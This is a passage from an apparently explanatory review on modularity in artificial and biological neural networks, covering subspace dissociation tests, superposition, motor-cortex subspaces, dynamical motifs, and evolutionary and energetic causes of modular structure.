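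The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. None is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that has become much more common. Han and colleagues also tested only how the models choose an immediate answer. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it can spread the computation over many tokens, and the neurons that matter just before the answer may not be the ones used to solve the problem.

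## Separate functions carried by the same neurons

Han and colleagues looked for modules by choosing a set of neurons for each task and replacing their activity. That method can miss a module that consists of a pattern of activity across many neurons. If every neuron takes part in two functions, ablating any group of neurons will probably damage both, even if the functions use different patterns.

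For example, in the earlier pair of units with activations *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, colour and shape share both units but occupy different directions. A network is modular at the level of subspaces if erasing activity in one subspace impairs function A but spares function B, and erasing activity in another does the reverse. This is the usual double dissociation, applied to directions in population activity instead of neurons.

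### Distributed codes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A distributed code spreads one feature, such as colour, over many neurons. The pair of units encodes both colour and shape this way, yet an experimenter can erase either feature on its own. But a distributed code need not contain subspaces that separate two functions.

Superposition is a different property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as representing more features than there are dimensions. Their smallest example stores two features in a single number:

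*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

Each feature is 1 with a small probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A decoder can read a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out. If *p* is 0.1, this decoder recovers 89% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder, which can only multiply *h* by a weight and add a constant, recovers at most half.

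Superposition can make subspace modularity impossible. If two features share a single direction, erasing that direction removes both. But if overlapping features always served the same function, a network could have superposition within its modules and none between them. Neurons that respond to several features aren't evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are still enough to keep the features perpendicular.

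Researchers often try to recover such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activity pattern from only a few of them. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature that people can understand. Shi and colleagues describe several problems, including that one feature can split into several dictionary entries. On some common tests, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

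A search for subspace modules tests whether one of two chosen functions can fail without the other failing, which doesn't require identifying every feature involved. Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't show which functions depend on which features.

### Which directions a network favours

Whether modules should line up with single units depends on whether a network treats those units differently from other directions. A purely linear network does not. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that if we rotate the activity of one layer by a matrix *O*, the next layer can undo the rotation:

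*W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The network computes the same function after the rotation, although every unit's activity has changed. Its individual units therefore have no special significance.

Activation functions remove this freedom because they act on each unit separately. In the 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares them to processor instructions that work on bytes, which encourage programmers to keep related information in the same byte. He calls the favoured directions a privileged basis. He says networks often align features with units for this reason, but many neurons still respond to unrelated things.

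Some evidence suggests that the favoured directions are similar across networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared the units of separately trained image classifiers and found that they matched better than chance, even when the networks had different architectures or training images. If the units were arbitrary, two networks might share subspaces, but we would not expect them to share axes within those subspaces.

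The range of the activation function also affects whether two functions share neurons. Two activity patterns are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If activity can't be negative, this happens only when no unit is active in both patterns, so keeping two functions' patterns at right angles pushes the units into separate groups. If activity can be negative, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both use both units.

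Multitask networks form clear groups of units with the softplus function, which is never negative, but not with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) offer a similar explanation for this difference in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They found similar clusters of tasks in the tanh networks, but these were not aligned with single units. The number of neurons may also matter. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about natural stimuli, the best non-negative code gives each neuron one underlying variable if there are enough neurons, and is distributed if there are too few.

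### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues turned these ideas into a series of tests. They multiply a layer's activity *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks of coordinates:

*Qh* = [*z*<sub>A</sub>, *z*<sub>B</sub>, *z*<sub>rest</sub>]

The first two blocks are for the two functions, and the last holds everything else. The tests differ in what *Q* may do:

- A reordering can only sort the units into blocks, so it succeeds only if different units serve the two functions.
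- A rotation can mix units but must preserve all lengths and angles.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, as long as the change is reversible.

In this scheme, every reordering is a rotation, and every rotation is a bounded linear map. The strictest test that succeeds shows how the network arranges the two functions. The units *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* fail the reordering test but pass the rotation test. If the units are instead *c* + *s* and *s*, colour changes the activity in the direction (1, 0) and shape changes it in the direction (1, 1). A rotation can't separate them because it preserves the 45° angle between these directions. A linear map can, by subtracting the second unit from the first to get *c*.

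The limit on stretching is the condition number, the ratio of the most a map stretches any direction to the least. To separate two directions at an angle *θ* in a plane, it must be at least

cot(*θ*/2)

This value is 1 at 90°, about 2.4 at 45° and about 115 at 1°. Without a limit on it, a linear map could separate any two directions that aren't exactly parallel.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained *Q* together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the correct output for task A from *z*<sub>A</sub> alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from *z*<sub>B</sub>. This training doesn't guarantee a double dissociation, because it doesn't require *z*<sub>A</sub> to be useless for task B. But they regularly checked an approximate measure of dissociation during training and kept the version of *Q* that scored highest.

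They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they applied *Q*, set one block to zero, converted the result back with *Q*⁻¹ and let the network continue. They scored the outcome with a double-dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

The drops are in accuracy, and the index is set to zero if the result is negative. For example, one set of networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue:

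| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining activity | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is a fairly strong dissociation, because guessing gives 50% and the index could therefore hardly have exceeded 0.37 here.

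Only the bounded linear map revealed the separation. Reordering and rotation both scored close to zero at every subspace size. The linear map needed about 15 of the 256 dimensions for each function, and larger subspaces brought little improvement. The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, since both tasks rely on activity outside their own subspaces.

### Modules that unit tests miss

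The main comparison used networks of 256 units trained on 11 of the tasks from the earlier multitask experiments. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no obvious computation in common. One required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Judged by fractional task variance, 74% of units in the softplus networks specialised in one of these tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. These are the double-dissociation scores:

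| How the activity was divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A network that responded in random directions would be right about 20% of the time in this experiment, so 0.73 is close to a complete dissociation. The tanh scores are lower, but the double dissociation is still substantial. A search for a better way to assign units to the two tasks raised the tanh network's unit score only to 0.08, so poor ranking alone does not explain the failure to find modules among its units.

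The softplus scores also show a weakness in the method. Every rotation is an allowed linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The linear score found in training was lower, so the training must have missed a better solution. A low score could therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network has no modules.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

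Saha and colleagues also tested vision and language models. They had no task outputs to train on for these models, so they used pairs of inputs that shared one property and differed in another. For vision, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 artworks. They trained one block of coordinates to give similar values for the same scene in different styles, and another to give similar values for different scenes in the same style.

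The language experiment used 3,900 pairs of paraphrases. For each original sentence, a language model wrote another with the same grammatical structure but different words. One block had to match sentences by meaning and the other by structure.

They judged the results mainly by retrieval. For a new image or sentence, they looked for its nearest neighbours within each subspace and counted how many shared the relevant property. If style has its own subspace, for example, neighbours in that subspace should match in style much more often than neighbours in the content subspace do. The table shows how many times more often the intended subspace found a match than the other one, for an image model called Swin-Base and the language model GPT-2 XL:

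| Allowed map | Style | Content | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 4.7 |

These two models represent each pair of properties in separate subspaces, but not in separate groups of units. Most of the other vision models gave similar results. The main exceptions were the ResNets, in which even the linear map hardly separated content from style. In other models, the content subspace also grouped images by shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

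Paraphrases often share words, which could make the meaning subspace seem to capture meaning better than it does. This is less of a problem for the syntax result, because the sentences with matching structures shared few words. The syntax result also illustrates how the human language network could separate syntax from meaning even though Fedorenko and colleagues found no voxels selective for syntax.

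Retrieval shows that a model represents two properties in different directions, but not that the model uses them. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition but not texture judgements.

In brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, the style subspace predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, while the content subspace was the better predictor in higher visual areas. In the brain's language network, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the syntax subspace, but the complete representation predicted it best.

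The comparison also worked across vision and language. The meaning of an image's caption predicted activity in the visual cortex better than the caption's syntax did. For images generated from sentences, content predicted activity in the language cortex better than style did. These results link the subspaces to known differences between brain areas, but they don't show that any one area contains separate subspaces for the two properties.

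### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A linear map on hundreds of dimensions has a great deal of freedom, so it might create a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this:

- In the motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. The learned maps had an average DDI of 0.261 in this test, and the random maps 0.0009.
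- Maps trained on shuffled motion and colour answers scored 0.010.
- They tried two pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay. Even the best linear setting scored no more than 0.052.
- They tried to separate the content of images of handwritten digits from the digit's category. This should be impossible, because the content determines the category, and the method did fail.

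These controls are convincing for the recurrent networks, where the researchers also ablated the subspaces. They are weaker for the vision and language models, where shuffling the content and style labels made the separation disappear. The network doesn't represent a shuffled label, whereas a sufficiently flexible linear map can always put two real properties in separate blocks if the model represents them in different directions.

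The limit on stretching is supposed to prevent this from being trivial, but some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000. Retrieval also measures distances after the map has stretched the space, so it could exaggerate differences that are tiny in the original activity. The rotation results avoid this objection because a rotation can't stretch anything. They are less dramatic but better evidence that the separation was already present in the original activity.

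### Preparing and making a movement

Neuroscientists had found separate subspaces in the cortex before this work. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, studied how monkeys can prepare to reach for a target without moving too early. Two monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, from the primary motor cortex and neighbouring premotor cortex.

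Most neurons were active both before and during the movement, and a statistical test showed no sign of separate groups for the two stages. But the relationships between neurons changed almost completely. The similarity between two neurons' responses during preparation explained only about 10% of the variance in their similarity during movement.

The researchers then applied PCA to each stage separately. The top ten components from preparation captured very little of the variance during movement, and vice versa. Random directions in a large space are often nearly perpendicular, so the researchers compared this result with random directions drawn from the space that the neurons' activity occupied. The preparation and movement subspaces overlapped less than the random ones.

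They also looked for two subspaces at exactly right angles. Two dimensions captured 68% and 70% of the preparatory variance in the two monkeys, and four other dimensions captured 66% and 73% of the movement variance. Most neurons contributed to both subspaces. This fits Thura and colleagues' finding that neurons in these areas vary continuously, though a population of such neurons can still have separate subspaces for different stages of a task.

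The two stages are still closely connected. A linear decoder predicted the later movement activity from the preparatory activity with an *R*² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other, so Elsayed and colleagues call the subspaces orthogonal but linked. If the movement activity develops from the preparatory activity, erasing the preparatory subspace at the wrong moment should also disrupt the movement. So two subspaces can be orthogonal without a double dissociation.

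None of the four motor cortex models tested had such separate subspaces. A later circuit model, in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, reproduces them. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends the analysis to regions across the brain in animals that responded by licking, and describes orthogonal dynamics around the time of action as brain-wide.

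*The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, interprets such findings as evidence that one continuous population of neurons can support several nearly independent processes. It also warns that plotting neural activity in too few dimensions can distort the data and make separate structures look continuous, so researchers should check that their results hold for different numbers of dimensions.

### Subspaces shared between tasks

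A useful module might serve several tasks, as a subroutine does in a computer program. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues looked for such reuse in two monkeys. The animals saw shapes that varied between a "bunny" and a "tee" and between red and green, and answered by looking at a target in one of the four corners of the screen:

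| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

Task C1 combines the colour judgement from task C2 with the eye movements from task S1. A decoder trained to read colour from 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during C2 also worked during C1. C1 and C2 required different eye movements, so the decoder must have used colour. A decoder for eye movements trained during S1 also worked during C1.

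In task C1, the shared colour signal appeared 63 milliseconds before the shared movement signal, and its strength on a given trial predicted the movement signal. The monkeys had to infer the current task from their rewards. As they discovered that it was C1, the accuracy of the shared colour decoder rose from 64% to 69%, while information about shape weakened.

Those accuracies are modest, since guessing would give 50%. The colour decoders transferred less well between tasks in the other cortical areas tested and did not transfer significantly in the striatum, but movement decoders transferred in every region. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports a related result for memory. Greater overlap between the subspaces used at different stages of a task was associated with better performance in the medial prefrontal cortex, but not in the posterior parietal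 cortex.

Both studies relied on decoding, so they show only that the cortex represents the same information similarly across tasks or stages. To show that the tasks depend on a shared module, researchers would need to disrupt the colour subspace and find that performance drops on C1 and C2 but not on S1.

### Dynamical motifs

Researchers can run that kind of test in artificial networks. Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points in the networks' activity, which are states that a network would stay in if its inputs didn't change. A ring of stable fixed points, for example, can store a direction, because the activity stays wherever on the ring the stimulus left it.

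The researchers call such a structure, together with the activity patterns around it, a dynamical motif. To find out whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually changed the input that specified the task and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the points moved smoothly from one task to the other without appearing, vanishing or changing stability.

Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring, even when one task required responding towards the stimulus and another away from it. Tasks that required remembering a category shared two stable points. Larger networks with no noise also shared motifs, so the sharing wasn't only due to limited capacity.

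In networks with non-negative units, clusters of units implemented the motifs. Ablating one cluster stopped the network from turning a remembered direction into a response, which impaired the tasks with delayed responses and left the others largely intact. However, the researchers had to choose where to divide the clusters and sometimes ablated two neighbouring ones together, so the clusters and motifs do not match exactly.

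Motifs also helped networks learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that together contained all the motifs needed for a third. They then froze every existing weight and trained only the input that signalled the new task. These networks learned the third task about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that lacked one of the necessary motifs learned the task more slowly and less reliably.

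This is good evidence that a computation can be modular, because the network reused a process and not just a representation. Reuse can also be partial. In the networks in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, choosing among three options used mostly the same subspace as several other kinds of choice but needed an extra dimension.

### Separate readouts and separate computations

Finding two subspaces from which a decoder can read two variables is much easier than finding two separate computations. For example, Saha and colleagues used regression in their motion and colour networks to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the direction that best predicted colour. Each direction explained about 77% of the variance in its variable, and the two were nearly perpendicular. But erasing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage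 point.

An experimenter who had only recorded the activity might have mistaken these directions for the motion and colour modules. Shi and colleagues warn against the same mistake in their scale of claims about features, which separates the claim that a feature can be decoded from the claim that it affects behaviour.

Two functions can have perfectly separate subspaces in one layer and still interact in the next layer's computation. Suppose two units carry *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, where *c* represents colour and *s* shape, and their values pass through a function that replaces negative values with zero. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, the outputs are 1 and 1, and their sum is 2. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 2, the outputs are 3 and 0, and their sum is 3. Before this step the sum depended only on colour, but now it also depends on shape.

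Ablating a subspace at every time step, as Saha and colleagues did in the recurrent networks, is a better test because it includes these later interactions. But setting a subspace to zero can put the network in a state it never normally enters, and some of the damage might come from that state rather than from the missing information. Replacing the activity with values from other trials would help separate the two explanations.

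Subspace modules also differ from modules made of separate neurons in the wiring they require and in how injury affects them. Saha and colleagues point out that a downstream circuit can use a group of specialised neurons by connecting only to them, which saves wiring. To read a subspace, it may need connections to the whole population. A stroke can't selectively remove a subspace spread over every neuron in an area. Cases like LM's, in which an injury destroyed motion vision but spared most other vision, are therefore evidence that functions are partly separated in tissue as well as in patterns of activity.

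### An attempt to reconcile the two sides

Several scientists from different sides of this debate have been working on it together. They include Nancy Kanwisher, who helped to discover the fusiform face area, and Stefano Fusi, a senior researcher on the study that found few types of neuron in the mouse cortex. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) presented an update from the group, *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, at a conference in August.

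They argue that many of the apparent contradictions have four related causes. Researchers define terms such as "modular" and "mixed selectivity" inconsistently. Some describe the responses of single neurons, while others describe the geometry of a whole population. Many of the properties researchers study depend on the variables they choose. Many of the theories have no clear test that could prove them wrong.

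Even for a single neuron, whether selectivity is mixed or pure can depend on the variables we choose. If *c* is an image's colour and *s* its shape, a neuron with the activation *c* + *s* has mixed selectivity when we describe images by *c* and *s*, but pure selectivity when we describe them by *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*. Both descriptions are correct, although one may be closer to what the rest of the brain uses.

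The group proposes precise definitions, each with a test and a standard example. These could settle disputes in which one side means neurons and the other means subspaces, but they would not resolve the disagreement between Hirokawa's group and Posani and colleagues, who both looked for clusters of single neurons and got different answers. That would require recording from the same areas during the same tasks.

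## Why modular structure arises

Researchers have proposed several causes of modular structure. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which they add one pressure to a network, evolve or train it many times, and see whether modules appear. A positive result shows that the pressure can produce modules, but something else may have produced them in the brain. Some proposed causes divide the wiring into groups, while others make single neurons specialise.

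### Goals that change

Simulated evolution, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best, usually produces networks without clear modules. If the goal never changes, even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but make its modules less distinct, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*.

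In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that logic circuits evolved modules if the goal kept changing and each new goal combined the same subproblems differently. They called these modularly varying goals. They switched the goal every 20 generations. The circuits evolved a module for each subproblem, and after a switch, evolution mostly had to rewire the connections between modules.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can work. Its outputs are

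*y*₁ = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂

*y*₂ = *cx*₁ + *dx*₂

Suppose a network turns inputs *x* and *y* into outputs *ax* + *by* and *cx* + *dy*, and the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). Any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 and *c* + *d* = 1 will do, including four weights of ½, which mix both inputs in both outputs. Now suppose this goal alternates with that of turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires *a* − *b* = 1 and *c* − *d* = −1. Only the network with *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0 meets both goals, and in it each input has its own pathway. Under a constant goal this network is no better than the mixed one, but when the goals alternate, networks close to it need the least change after each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) solves a simple model of changing goals mathematically and suggests why evolution can be much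 faster when goals change this way than when they stay the same.

It is unclear how much natural modularity this explains. The study of bacteria found a link between how variable a species' environment is and how modular its metabolic network is, but a 2013 paper, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, questioned that finding. Changing goals don't always increase modularity in simulations either. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the targets for simulated gene networks alternated, but modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of each target changed.

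### The cost of connections

An animal has to build and maintain its neural connections and spend energy sending signals along them, and long connections delay those signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selection for less wiring could produce modules even if the goal never changed.

They used a task from the research on changing goals. A network received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both halves contained an object, meaning one of a set of patterns. It could do this by checking each half separately and combining the answers. One group of populations evolved for performance alone. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so performance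 remained more important.

After 25,000 generations, the researchers compared 50 runs of each kind. They also took networks that solved the task perfectly and changed the question to whether either half contained an object, or the reverse, and counted how many generations the networks needed to adapt:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
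| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate nodes that solve each half perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly existed at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. Selection for low cost therefore pushed populations toward highly modular networks, whose modules made them easier to adapt. This selection produced about as much modularity as the strongest effect of changing goals, and combining the two pressures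 produced even more.

The result doesn't depend on the left and right inputs being far apart. Modularity remained high when input positions were randomised, and when the penalty applied to the number of connections instead of their length. However, a connection penalty also raised modularity on a task with no separate parts, reporting whether any four pixels were black. Penalising connections can therefore produce structural modules even when there are no separate functions for them to perform. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection penalties also led networks to arrange modules within larger modules. Without the penalty, this hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

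These networks were tiny and were evolved one mutation at a time. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues (2023) instead gave the units of a recurrent network positions in space and trained the network with a penalty on its connections. The penalty was larger for longer connections and also depended on how easily signals could travel between the two units through the rest of the network. The system developed some of the characteristics and tactics of human brains, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023). The wiring became modular, but the units had mixed selectivity, so a wiring penalty can evidently group connections without limiting each unit to a single function.

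Later studies in this line of work support the main result. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the penalty and the network size in a simulated foraging task. A stronger penalty produced shorter connections and greater modularity, and the best strength depended on the number of units. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) found that spatial networks have an unusually orderly kind of modularity. Their connections are easy to interpret given the spatial constraints, which is less true of modules in ordinary networks.

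The shape of the space also matters. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, recurrent networks predicted the brain activity of people in an MRI scanner only when the networks were laid out in space like real brain regions. The networks acquired their geometry early in training and lost some of it as they learned the task.

Without a penalty on long connections, functional groups need not match the wiring. Liu, Khona and colleagues point out that recurrent networks trained on several related tasks often contain groups of units with similar activity, but the units in a group are neither close together nor especially strongly connected to one another. Such groups can depend on the current input, so they are less likely than groups built into the wiring to be present when the network needs the same subtask again.

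### Smooth gradients and discrete modules

Besides evolving and learning, brains grow, and growth could create modules before they have any use. The best-studied example involves grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an area important for navigation. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of several places that form a hexagonal lattice. The cells are grouped into modules, and those in the same module share the same lattice spacing. The spacing jumps by an average factor of 1.4 to 1.7 from one module to the next, although many properties of the surrounding tissue change gradually.

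Kang and Balasubramanian (2019) showed in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* how a gradual change could produce discrete grid modules. In their model, the distance over which neurons inhibit one another increases smoothly along the entorhinal cortex. On its own, this would make the grid spacing increase smoothly too. When neurons along the same axis also excite one another, the network settles into a few discrete spacings.

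Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete (2025) proposed a more general mechanism called peak selection, which also combines two kinds of interaction between nearby neurons. For example, one kind might allow only activity patterns with spacings of 1, 2 or 3, while the other favours a spacing that rises smoothly from 1 at one end of the tissue to 3 at the other. Activity at each point takes the allowed spacing closest to the favoured one, so the tissue splits into three modules, with borders where the favoured spacing passes 1.5 and 2.5. If the tissue were twice as long, the gradient would stretch and there would still be three modules.

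This is a simplified picture, but the real model has the same property. According to MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, the number of modules doesn't change with the size of the system, so mice and humans could use the same rules to build their navigation circuits. The theory also predicts simple ratios between the spacings of neighbouring modules. Chandra reports in a talk abstract that the mechanism fits existing grid-cell data better than earlier models do. This fit tests the pattern but not the cause, since nobody has changed the gradient in an animal and counted the modules. The mechanism doesn't require a task, so it can explain how modules form but not whether they are useful.

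### The energy cost of activity

Neurons use energy to fire and to maintain connections. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) works out when these energy demands should lead a population to encode each variable in separate neurons. It defines a representation as modular if each neuron's activity depends on at most one variable. This requirement, pure selectivity, is much stricter than having groups of similar neurons.

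Their basic model encodes several variables in the firing rates of neurons and then recovers the variables from those rates. It must recover them perfectly, firing rates can't be negative, and the total cost should be as low as possible:

cost = average of Σ *z*ᵢ² + *λ* × (sum of squared weights)

Here *z*ᵢ is the firing rate of neuron *i*, and *λ* sets how much the weights matter. Because rates can't fall below zero, a neuron that encodes a variable with negative values needs a baseline rate. A high baseline uses energy all the time, so the best code needs only low baselines.

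For example, let *a* and *b* be two variables that each range from −1 to 1. One way to encode them is with two separate neurons, whose rates are *a* + 1 and *b* + 1. Another is with two mixed neurons, whose rates are

(*a* + *b*)/√2 + *k* and (*a* − *b*)/√2 + *k*

Dividing by √2 makes the weights cost the same in both codes, and *k* is the lowest baseline that keeps the rates from becoming negative. The cheaper code depends on which combinations of *a* and *b* occur:

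| Combinations of (*a*, *b*) | Baseline, separate neurons | Baseline, mixed neurons | Energy, separate neurons | Energy, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but *a* = *b* 80% of the time | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 1 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

In the top row, *a* and *b* are sometimes both −1, so their sum reaches its minimum and the mixed neuron needs a high baseline. In the bottom row, one variable is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, so a lower baseline is enough and mixing saves energy. The middle row shows that correlation alone doesn't favour mixing. Its variables are strongly correlated, but every combination of extremes still occurs, and separate neurons use less energy.

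Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for any number of variables. For two, after subtracting their means, the best code uses separate neurons if

(min(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*))² + 2*w*₁*w*₂⟨*ab*⟩ > (*w*₁ min *a*)² + (*w*₂ min *b*)²

for every pair of nonzero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, where min is the lowest value in the data and ⟨*ab*⟩ is the average product of the two variables. (The formula assumes that each variable's lowest value is no further from its mean than its highest value.) The condition always holds if all combinations of extremes occur. It also has a geometric form. The lowest values and the correlation define an ellipse, and the neurons should separate if the shape that encloses all the data points also encloses the ellipse. In the top row of the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 and the data form a square around it. In the bottom row, the circle is the same but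 the data form a diamond that cuts through it.

The condition is so precise that removing a single data point can change the best code from separate to mixed, as simulations confirmed. The researchers then tested looser versions of the prediction in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden units separated the two answers when all combinations were equally common. Removing combinations of extreme values made the units increasingly mixed, but introducing correlations while keeping those combinations had a much smaller effect. Without the energy penalties and the ban on negative activity, the units didn't separate the two answers at all.

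The theory is precise partly because it requires the network to recover the variables perfectly. If small errors are allowed, the best code can ignore extremely rare combinations of variables. The theory also omits noise. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found that a penalty based on Poisson noise, which grows with a neuron's firing rate, makes the wiring modular. The energy cost in the model of Dorrell and colleagues makes different neurons respond to different variables, but doesn't by itself require neurons that respond to the same variable to connect to one another.

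### Grid cells and rewards

Dorrell and colleagues used their theory to explain two experiments that seemed to conflict about how rewards affect grid cells. In 2019, Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the cells' lattices, but the cells still encoded only position. In the same year, Boccara and colleagues found that the lattices warped towards the rewards, so the cells encoded a mixture of position and reward.

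The rewards in Boccara's experiment stayed in fixed places throughout a day, so many combinations of the animal's position and its displacement from a reward could never occur. Butler's animals alternated between searching for randomly placed rewards and going to a particular rewarded location, so all combinations were possible, though some were much more common than others. An earlier theory could not explain the difference because it required the variables to be statistically independent, and position and reward were related in both experiments.

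To test their explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their position and their displacement from a reward in simulated rooms. The rewards were in one of two fixed places in some rooms and scattered at random in others. The networks used separate units for position and displacement as long as some of the rooms had random rewards. When every room had fixed rewards, units encoded a mix of the two.

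The simulation matches both experiments, but the researchers knew the results beforehand, and the experiments may have differed in other ways that matter. A stronger test would vary the rewards in the same animals. The theory predicts that adding a modest number of sessions with random rewards would make mixed grid cells purely spatial again.

The same paper gives another reason to be careful about mixed selectivity. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would seem to respond to a mixture of those two. Some mixed neurons in cortex could likewise be specialised for variables that nobody measured, although the researchers don't think this explains all of them.

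### Interference between tasks

Modules can also protect one function from changes to another. If two tasks depend on the same weights, improving one may damage the other. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, studied gene networks that had to produce a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one. Modules evolved because they stopped the two patterns from interfering with each other. Unlike in Kashtan and Alon's experiments, a single network had to produce both patterns with no genetic change in between, which is closer to how the same genes build different organs in a body.

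It is also closer to a neural network that learns many tasks at once. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that changing goals may explain why training on several tasks produces modules. But the networks that learned 20 tasks in random order had to stay able to perform all of them, so interference between tasks seems the better explanation. Networks can avoid interference without separate groups of units, though. Those that learned the tasks one after another did so by protecting important weights, without forming clear groups, and two tasks can use different subspaces of the same units.

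The causes of modularity can work together. Salatiello describes research in which networks biased towards short connections forgot less when they learned new tasks. The short connections may have produced modules, which may have limited interference between tasks.

### Flexible tasks and hidden groups

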